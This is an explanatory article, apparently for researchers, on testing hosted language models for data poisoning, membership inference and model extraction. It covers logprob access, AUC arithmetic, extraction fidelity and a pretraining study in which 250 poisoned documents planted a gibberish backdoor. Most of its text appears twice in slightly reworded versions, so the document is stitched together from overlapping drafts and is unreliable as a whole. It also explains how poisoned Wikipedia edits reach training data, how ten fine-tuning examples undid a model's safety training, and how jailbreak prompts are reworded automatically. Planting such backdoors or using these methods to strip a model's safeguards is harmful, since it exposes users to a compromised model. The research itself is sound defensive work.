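# Testing hosted language models for data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction

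## The three attacks, and why they are harder to test than prompts

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training runs the program over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers used to compute each prediction, to reduce its errors. Most people use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, through a chat product or a programming interface (API), and they see only what the provider chooses to return.

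Much of the security research on hosted models concerns input attacks, which work only through what the model reads during use. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its provider trained it to withhold. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. Data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction predate chatbots and concern the model's training data and weights.

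The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker controls and wants. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and adds or alters examples to make the trained model behave in a chosen way. The behaviour is a backdoor if it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To use a backdoor, someone must get the examples into training, and someone must later put the trigger in the model's input.

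Membership inference and model extraction require only the ability to send queries, with no control over training. In membership inference, the attacker wants to learn whether a particular text was in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker wants to recover some of the model's parameters or build a second model that behaves like it. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe poisoning as going from data to model, membership inference from model to data, and extraction from model to model. Poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, while a backdoor can make it harder to extract.

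These tests are customarily called attacks, though the person running one may not be an attacker. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book needs a membership test, and a firm that bought a customised model from a contractor has reason to look for poisoning. Extraction overlaps with distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models, and the practice counts as extraction when they use someone else's model without permission.

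### What the tester can see

The tests that are possible depend on how much access the tester has to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can read the model's internal states, compute how each weight affects an answer and retrain the model at will. Grey-box access includes the model's scores for possible next tokens and the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to continue training it on the tester's own data. Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and read outputs, and in its most limited form, text-only access, the tester gets only the generated text. NIST uses the same colours differently, to describe what an attacker knows about the system, such as its architecture.

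The scores deserve a closer look, because many of the tests depend on them. For each position in a text the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all tokens j.

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the logarithms of those probabilities, called logprobs, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The logprobs are the logits shifted by a constant, so an API that returns them reveals a lot about the last step of the model's computation. They also let a tester read off a token's probability, whereas estimating a probability of one in a thousand from text alone takes thousands of samples.

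A membership test usually needs logprobs for text the tester supplies, but some APIs return them only for text the model has just generated. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) ran into this limit and had to use a weaker measure, the model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" as its first word. Other services tried in the same study refused logprob requests or returned nothing usable. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that the auditor can obtain the probability of each token in any chosen text, which is reasonable for a model on the auditor's own machine but increasingly unrealistic for a commercial service.

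*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs on request. The newest commercial models often do not return them. A post in the OpenAI user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the GPT-5 series error message, which says that reasoning models do not support logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) listed the same restriction when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

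Researchers have recently responded by working from text alone. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates probabilities from the continuations a model writes, and its experiments include proprietary models. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted models, found through searches that ran to June 2026. Their catalogue of attacks lists membership inference as needing logprobs, and none of the representative studies they cite for it ran on a production service.

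A provider's fine-tuning service is a different kind of access because it gives the customer some control over training. The customer uploads examples and can then use an altered copy of the model, which stays on the provider's servers. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For poisoning researchers, the service is the nearest thing to a training run on a commercial model. But it covers only a short final stage of training on a small dataset, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of examples scattered through the trillions of tokens used earlier.

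### Why a jailbreak is quick to test

Jailbreaks are easier to test than these attacks. The tester types a request, reads the answer, rewords the request and tries again, and may try dozens of versions in an afternoon. The tester can judge each attempt from the request and the answer alone. Programs can also do the rewording. One method in the review by Zhou and colleagues uses a second language model to revise the prompt and succeeds within about twenty queries.

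The review suggests that researchers have concentrated on the attacks that are most convenient to test. In the largest group, with 30 studies, a user who can only send queries tries to make the model misbehave. Attackers in the supply chain, who tamper with training data or model files, appear in 5 studies, and users of fine-tuning services in 3. None of the 50 defences in the review addresses the supply chain. Zhou and colleagues warn that their collection is not exhaustive, but the real imbalance is probably larger, because they included only a representative sample of the work on misbehaviour.

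### A poisoning test needs a training run

To test whether a set of poisoned examples works, a researcher has to train a model on data that contains them, then compare its behaviour with and without the trigger. The researcher also needs a second model, trained on the same data without the poison, to see what would have happened anyway. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, so they usually train a smaller one from scratch. Even that is expensive, and the largest such experiment so far needed the resources of an AI company.

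The other option is to search the finished model for a backdoor that somebody else may have planted, without knowing the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token sequences, and a well-made backdoor leaves the model's behaviour unchanged on all of them except the trigger. A tester who fails to jailbreak a model a hundred times has learned something about how robust it is, but a tester looking for a backdoor would expect a hundred ordinary answers whether or not the model had one. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

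An auditor with more access can narrow the search for poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audits a fine-tuned model by comparing it with its base model, using the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. This doesn't require weights or training data, but it does require query access to both models and a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one. The customer of a finished chatbot ordinarily has neither that access nor such a list.

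### A membership test needs texts with known answers

A membership test gives each text a score, and a high score is supposed to mean that the text was in the training data. To check this, the tester must run the test on texts known to have been in the data (members) and texts known not to have been (non-members). Providers seldom publish their training data, so for a hosted model the tester usually has no confirmed examples of either.

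When it is known which items are members, three figures measure how well the test works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold the tester sets. In an invented example, five members score 90, 80, 60, 50 and 30, and five non-members score 70, 40, 35, 20 and 10.

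| Flag a text if it scores at least | Members flagged | TPR | Non-members flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 90, 80 | 40% | none | 0% |
| 55 | 90, 80, 60 | 60% | 70 | 20% |
| 40 | 90, 80, 60, 50 | 80% | 70, 40 | 40% |

The third figure, the AUC, doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The ten texts make 25 such pairs, and the member scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

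An AUC of 0.8 would not support an accusation. Suppose a tester applies the middle threshold to 1,000 texts, of which 10 were in the training data. The test flags about 6 of the 10, along with 198 of the other 990, so only 3% of the flagged texts are members. A low AUC can also hide a useful test. A test that ranks a tenth of all members above every non-member and ranks the rest at random has an AUC of only 0.55, but it can identify that tenth with no false positives. Careful studies therefore report the TPR at a very low FPR. However, measuring an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of known non-members, which brings back the original difficulty.

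### An extraction test needs something to compare with

Anyone who claims to have copied a model has to show that the copy matches the original, and "matches" can mean several things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gave the definitions that later work still uses. The definitions are for classifiers, which assign each input x to one of a fixed set of labels.

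- Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct label, with inputs drawn from the task the model is for. The copy may do better than the original.
- Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same label as the original, right or wrong, on inputs from some chosen distribution.
- Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input.

If the target model, the one under attack, answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a copy that answers all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. A copy that repeats every answer of the target, including its ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A thief who wants a product will take the accurate copy. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants the faithful one, because an attack developed in private on a faithful copy is likely to work on the target too.

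A copy can match the original model's output on every input and still have different weights. In a common type of network, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Queries cannot distinguish the two versions, so Jagielski and colleagues treat functional equivalence, meaning matching outputs on every input, as the most that an attack by queries can achieve.

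They also proved that functional equivalence can be very hard to achieve and to verify. They constructed networks that return zero on all but 1 in p^k inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take and k grows with the width of the network. Finding those inputs takes on the order of p^k queries in the worst case. For images with 256 levels per pixel and k = 10, that is about 10^24. Deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with the weights of both, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. These worst cases were built to be difficult, and real models may be far more tractable, but the results rule out an efficient general procedure for certifying that a copy is perfect.

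Model extraction is hard to test on a hosted language model for more mundane reasons. If a researcher recovers part of the weights, only the provider can confirm that they are correct. The team that recovered one layer of OpenAI's models relied on OpenAI to confirm the result. If the researcher instead trains a student model on the target's answers, they have to train it before they can measure anything, then compare it with a similar model that never saw those answers to tell what the copying contributed. Fidelity is also harder to define for free text than for labels, since two answers can differ in every sentence and agree in substance.

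### Models that change, and tests that break the rules

Membership and extraction tests take many queries, often over days or weeks, and the model may change in that time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that a deployed model may be trained further, compressed to save computing costs, replaced by a distilled version or given a new system prompt (the provider's or developer's standing instructions). Sometimes the provider announces the change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, without renaming either model, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. The name "chat-latest" points by design to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to a new version in August 2026 and again in October.

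Unannounced changes are worse for research, and so are intermediaries that serve something other than the model they advertise. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit in which 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared endpoints by their answers to factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even the mistakes are repeatable. In controlled trials, the method detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. On six resale platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. A flag shows a mismatch with the reference model but does not establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a membership score or trained student model obtained through such an endpoint may reflect a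 different model from the one the tester meant to study.

After a model is updated, a jailbreak tester can retry the same prompt, but a membership tester has to recalibrate the whole test, and someone extracting the model may have trained a student model on answers from two different models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that logprobs can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but this helps only where the provider returns logprobs. Charnock and colleagues ask for a more direct remedy, which is to let evaluators keep access to the same version after a newer one replaces it.

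The provider's terms can also make testing harder. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure service, warns that attempts to extract a model's raw reasoning by unapproved means may violate its acceptable use policy and lead to throttling or suspension. A researcher testing for extraction can send much the same queries as a competitor carrying it out. The researchers who recovered a layer of OpenAI's models asked the company's permission first. A tester without permission risks losing the account partway through the experiment.

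### The argument that the problems themselves have become harder

The obstacles described so far are practical, and a cooperative provider could conceivably remove most of them. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., February 2025) argues that language models also pose a more fundamental problem, because attacks and defences have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Much of the previous decade's research was on image classifiers. An attacker could change each pixel by a small fixed amount and succeeded if the label came out wrong. These rules were clear and made progress easy to measure, yet researchers still failed to build classifiers that reliably withstood such attacks. The paper argues that, with language models, another decade of work may yield little.

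Poisoning is the only research area in the paper with all seven of the listed difficulties. A backdoor in a classifier ties a trigger to a label, but in a language model the planted behaviour is something like spreading misinformation, which is difficult to specify. The provider's later training also works against that behaviour and can overwrite what an attacker planted earlier. Researchers have no good account of what makes a poisoned example effective, so they cannot search systematically for the worst case. A single training run can cost millions of dollars, so they also cannot afford the repeated runs and clean comparison models that a rigorous experiment needs.

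Rando and colleagues question whether "member" still has a clear meaning in membership inference, because training data contain many copies and near-copies of the same material. A model may be able to recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* without any of the novels in its data, because encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan discussions describe it. Providers do not set aside a random sample of non-members for outsiders to use, and the non-members that researchers collect afterwards tend to differ from the members in other ways too. Providers also keep training on newer text after the official cut-off date, so the set of members changes.

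Their last objection is to my mind the hardest to get round, and it concerns the logic of the test.

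## The three attacks, and why they are harder to test than prompts

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes each prediction using billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training by running the program over a very large body of text and adjusting them to reduce its errors. Most people use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, through a chat product or a programming interface (API), and they see only what the provider chooses to return.

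Much of the security research on hosted models concerns input attacks, which work only through what the model reads during use. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its provider trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. Data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction predate chatbots and concern the training data and the weights.

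The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker controls and what the attacker wants. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples to make the trained model behave in a chosen way. If the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, it is a backdoor. A backdoor requires control at two stages, because somebody must get the examples into the training data and somebody must later put the trigger in the model's input.

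Membership inference and model extraction require only the ability to send queries, not control over training. In membership inference, the attacker wants to learn whether a particular text was in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker wants to recover some of the model's parameters or build a second model that behaves like it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) represents poisoning as an arrow from data to model, membership inference as one from model to data, and extraction as one from model to model. Poisoning can also make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, while a backdoor can make it harder to extract.

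All three are called attacks, but the person testing for them may not be an attacker. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book needs a membership test. A firm that bought a customised model from a contractor has reason to check it for poisoning. Extraction overlaps with distillation, which is the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models, and distillation becomes extraction when they do it to someone else's model without permission.

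### What the tester can see

Which tests are possible depends on the tester's access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. A tester with white-box access has the weights, and can read the model's internal states, compute how each weight affects an answer and retrain the model. Grey-box access includes the model's scores for possible next tokens and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on the tester's own data. Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and read outputs, and in its most limited form, text-only access, the tester sees only the generated text. NIST uses the same colour terms differently, to describe what an attacker knows about the system, such as its architecture.

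Many of the tests depend on those scores. For each position in a text the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all tokens j.

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the logarithms of those probabilities (the logprobs) are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The logprobs are the logits shifted by a constant, so an API that returns them reveals a good deal about the model's final computation. Logprobs also let a tester read a token's probability directly, whereas estimating a probability of one in a thousand from text alone takes thousands of samples.

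Some APIs return logprobs only for text the model has just generated, but a membership test usually needs them for text the tester supplies. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) faced this limit and had to use a weaker measure, the model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" as its first word. Other services tried in the same study refused logprob requests or returned nothing usable. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that the auditor can obtain the probability of each token in any chosen text, which is reasonable for a model on the auditor's own machine but increasingly unrealistic for a commercial service.

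*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs on request, but some of the best-known commercial models do not. A post in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces an error message for the GPT-5 series saying that reasoning models do not support logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) listed the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra when the company released it in September 2026.

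Researchers have responded by working from text alone. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates probabilities from the continuations a model writes, and its experiments include proprietary models. This approach is recent. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of hosted models from searches that ran to June 2026. Its catalogue of attacks lists membership inference as needing logprobs, and none of the representative studies it cites for that attack ran on a production service.

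A provider's fine-tuning service gives the customer some control over training. The customer uploads examples and gets to use an altered copy of the model, which stays on the provider's servers. Zhou and colleagues recount an experiment in which ten adversarial examples, at a cost of under $0.20, were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning is the closest a poisoning researcher can get to a training run on a commercial model. But it covers only a short final stage of training, on a small dataset, so a result there is weak evidence about poisoned examples scattered through the trillions of tokens a model sees earlier.

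### Why a jailbreak is quick to test

Jailbreaks are easier to test because the tester writes the input, sees the output and needs nothing else to judge the attempt. The tester types a request, reads the answer, rewords the request and tries again, and may go through dozens of versions in an afternoon. Programs can also do the rewording. One method in the review by Zhou and colleagues has a second language model revise the prompt, within about twenty queries.

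Judging by the review, researchers have mostly studied the attacks that are easiest to test. The largest group, 30 studies, covers users who can only query the model and try to make it misbehave. Five studies cover supply-chain attackers, who tamper with training data or model files, and three cover users of fine-tuning services. None of the 50 defences in the review addresses the supply chain. Zhou and colleagues warn that their collection is not exhaustive, but such a large gap is unlikely to result from the search terms alone.

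### A poisoning test needs a training run

To test whether a set of poisoned examples works, a researcher has to train a model on data that contains them, then check its behaviour with and without the trigger. A second model, trained on the same data without the poison, shows what would have happened anyway. An outsider can't do any of this with a commercial model. The usual substitute is a smaller model that the researcher trains from scratch, but even that is expensive. An AI company backed one of the largest such experiments, which used 250 poisoned documents.

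The other option is to search the finished model for a backdoor somebody else may have planted, without knowing the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token sequences, and a well-made backdoor leaves the model's behaviour unchanged on nearly all of them. A tester who fails to jailbreak a model a hundred times learns something about how robust it is, whereas a hundred ordinary answers are to be expected whether or not the model has a backdoor. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

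An auditor with more access can narrow the search. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audits a fine-tuned model by comparing it with its base model, using the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. This doesn't require weights or training data, but it does require query access to both models and a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one, neither of which the customer of a finished chatbot ordinarily has.

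### A membership test needs texts with known answers

A membership test scores each text, and a high score should mean that the text was in the training data. To check this, the tester must run the test on known members (texts that were in the data) and known non-members (texts that were not). Providers of hosted models seldom publish their training data, so the tester usually has no known examples of either.

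When the tester knows the answers, three figures describe how good the test is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags by mistake. Both depend on where the tester sets the threshold. In an invented example, five members score 90, 80, 60, 50 and 30, and five non-members score 70, 40, 35, 20 and 10.

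| Flag a text if it scores at least | Members flagged | TPR | Non-members flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 90, 80 | 40% | none | 0% |
| 55 | 90, 80, 60 | 60% | 70 | 20% |
| 40 | 90, 80, 60, 50 | 80% | 70, 40 | 40% |

The remaining figure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The ten texts make 25 such pairs, and the member scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

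An AUC of 0.8 would not support an accusation that a particular text was in the training data. Suppose a tester applies the middle threshold to 1,000 texts, of which 10 were in the training data. The test flags about 6 of the 10, along with 198 of the other 990, so only 3% of the flagged texts are members. A test with a low AUC can still be useful. If it places a tenth of all members above every non-member and guesses about the rest, its AUC is only 0.55, but it can identify that tenth without any false alarms. Careful studies therefore report the TPR at a very low FPR. However, measuring an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of known non-members, which brings back the original difficulty.

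### An extraction test needs something to compare with

Anyone who claims to have copied a model has to show that the copy matches the original, and "matches" can mean several things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gave definitions for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Later work, such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), has adopted these definitions.

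- Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct label, with inputs drawn from the task the model is for. The copy may do better than the original.
- Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same label as the original, right or wrong, on inputs from some chosen distribution.
- Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input.

Suppose a target model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A copy that answers all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity to the target. A copy that repeats all the target's answers, including its ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A thief who wants a product will prefer the more accurate copy, while an attacker doing reconnaissance will prefer the more faithful one, because an attack developed privately on that copy is more likely to succeed against the target.

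A copy that matches the original model's every output may still have different weights. In a common type of network, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Because queries can't distinguish the two versions, Jagielski and colleagues treat functional equivalence as the most that an attack by queries can achieve.

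They also proved that a perfect copy can be very hard to make and to verify. They constructed networks that return zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs, at most 1 in p^k, where p is the number of values each input feature can take and k grows with the width of the network. Finding those inputs takes on the order of p^k queries in the worst case, which is about 10^24 for images with 256 levels per pixel and k = 10. Deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who holds the weights of both, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. These networks were designed to be difficult, and real models may be far easier to copy and check, but a general procedure for certifying that a copy is perfect is unlikely.

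Model extraction is hard to test on a hosted language model for practical reasons. If a researcher recovers part of the weights, only the provider can confirm that they are right. If the researcher instead trains a student model on the target's answers, they can't measure the result until training ends. They then need to compare the student with a similar model that never saw those answers to tell what the copying contributed. Fidelity, meaning how closely the student matches the target, is also harder to define for free text than for labels, because two answers can say the same thing in different words.

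### Models that change, and tests that break the rules

Membership and extraction tests can take many queries over days or weeks, and the model may change in that time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression, distillation and a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's own) as ways a deployed model can change. Sometimes the provider announces the change. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images without renaming either model, and recommended that customers working with images rerun their evaluations. The name "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to a new version in August 2026 and again in October.

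Unannounced changes are worse for research, and so are intermediaries that serve something other than the advertised model. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit from mid-2024 in which 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared endpoints by their answers to factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its mistakes are repeatable. In controlled trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions of one model for another and flagged none of 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. A flag shows that an endpoint doesn't match the reference but doesn't establish why. Any mismatch is a problem for testers, because a membership score or a student model obtained through that endpoint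 may reflect some other model.

When a provider updates a model, a jailbreak tester only needs to resend the prompt. A membership tester has to recalibrate the whole test, and an extractor may have trained a student model on answers from two different models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that logprobs can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but this helps only if the provider returns logprobs. Charnock and colleagues favour the more direct remedy of letting evaluators keep access to a version after a newer one replaces it.

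The provider's terms may also restrict testing. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure service, warns that attempts to extract a model's raw reasoning by unapproved means may violate its acceptable use policy and lead to throttling or suspension. A researcher testing for extraction can send much the same queries as a competitor carrying it out. The team that recovered one layer of OpenAI's models asked the company's permission beforehand. A tester without permission risks losing the account halfway through the experiment.

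### The argument that the problems themselves have become harder

A cooperative provider could remove most of these obstacles, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (February 2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the problems themselves have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models. Much of the previous decade's research was on image classifiers. An attacker could change each pixel by a fixed small amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. The rules were clear and progress was easy to measure, but researchers still failed to build classifiers that reliably withstood such attacks. Since language models pose harder problems, the researchers argue that another decade of work may yield little.

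Poisoning is the only research area in the paper that faces all seven difficulties the paper lists. A backdoor in a classifier ties a trigger to a label, but in a language model the planted behaviour is something like spreading misinformation, which is harder to specify. Providers often train against such behaviour, and this training can overwrite what an attacker planted at an earlier stage. Researchers also have no good explanation of what makes a poisoned example effective, so they cannot search systematically for the worst case. They cannot afford the repeated runs and clean comparison models that a rigorous experiment needs, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

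Rando and colleagues question whether "member" still has a clear meaning in membership inference. Training data contain many copies and near-copies of the same material. A model may be able to recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* without any of the novels in its data, because encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan discussions describe it. Providers do not set aside a random sample of non-members for outsiders to use, and the non-members that researchers collect afterwards tend to differ from members in other ways too. Providers may also add newer text after the official cut-off date.

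Their last objection is the hardest to overcome. A membership test has to show that the model treats a text in a way that would be unlikely if the text had been absent from training. With a small classifier, a researcher can retrain the model several times without the text and see how it behaves. Nobody outside the company can do that with a commercial language model, so the test lacks a null hypothesis, a description of how the model would treat the text if it had not been trained on it.

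Jailbreaks and membership inference are hard to test for different reasons. The paper finds six of its seven difficulties in jailbreaks and only three in membership inference, so by that count jailbreaks seem harder. Anyone can try a jailbreak in a minute, but people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful. Whether a given file was in the training data has a yes-or-no answer, duplicates aside, but the tester cannot find it out. The paper's list does not include model extraction. Recovering parameters is probably the best defined of these problems, since the numbers are either right or wrong, but it is hard to get somebody to confirm them.

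Rando and colleagues also present views opposed to their own. The most appealing is that the field has at last turned to real problems. On this view, limits on pixel changes were always a stand-in for security, and the work may seem to be getting harder only because researchers now face attackers who respect no such limits. This seems right, but it doesn't make the problems easier to solve. A publisher has good reason to ask whether a company trained on its books, even though the question is messy for researchers and as hard to answer as before.

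Other critics say that jailbreaks should be simpler than the old problem, since a model need only avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful knowledge can come out in many forms, including a series of innocent-looking answers. Some critics trust layers of filters to make failures rare enough, and others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues grant that the layers protect users and that newer models may generally be harder to attack. But they worry that the layers also keep outsiders from testing the system rigorously, and that better average performance doesn't rule out a rare successful attack.

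Despite this, they did not soften the thesis, and the version for the 2026 ICML conference is titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The 2025 paper gives milder practical advice, which is that researchers should make clear whether they mean to expose a weakness in a real system or to advance understanding. A fuzzy definition is tolerable for the first aim if the harm is plain, but the second calls for a small and formally defined problem. For the three attacks, that choice often amounts to whether to query a commercial service or train one's own model. Querying a commercial service gives results about a real system, but researchers may never learn whether those results are correct. Researchers who train their own models know the right answers but have to argue that the results carry over to real systems.

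## Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers who studied poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. Under that assumption, large models look fairly safe because they train on more text than small ones. An attacker who has to poison one token in every thousand would need more poisoned text for each new generation of models, until the amount became impractical.

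In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage, which used 100 billion tokens of mostly web text. Post-training then turned each model into a chatbot, using examples of good answers and comparisons between better and worse ones. The researchers planted backdoors that made a model write gibberish, repeat private text from its prompt or comply with harmful requests. In other models they planted a factual error or a product preference that needed no trigger. After post-training they could still measure every effect except the compliance with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor survived even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the pretraining data.

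Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could reach 0.1% of the training data, using an estimate from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) by Carlini and colleagues. Dataset builders copy Wikipedia from periodic snapshots, so a malicious edit that is live during a snapshot stays in the copy even if an editor soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the open model whose methods Zhang and colleagues followed. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 0.28% of the training set, nearly three times the 0.1% needed.

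That margin depends on the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open dataset. An attacker with 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would hold about 0.004% of all documents in the dataset, so Wikipedia alone would not be enough if the attack needed a 0.1% share.

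The 2024 experiment couldn't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the absolute amount. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% of the data was always a million tokens.

### The 72 models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

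The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual number of tokens, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, the team trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and repeated each version with three random seeds to see how much results varied by chance, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

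The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. This isn't very useful to an attacker, but researchers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. They can't do that with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a model without safety training tends to give those answers anyway.

To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens t(1) to t(N), it is

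perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(t(i))),

where p(t(i)) is the probability that a model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 4.6. If every token has a probability of 1%, it is 100. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was noticeably worse by then.

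With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size with 100. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

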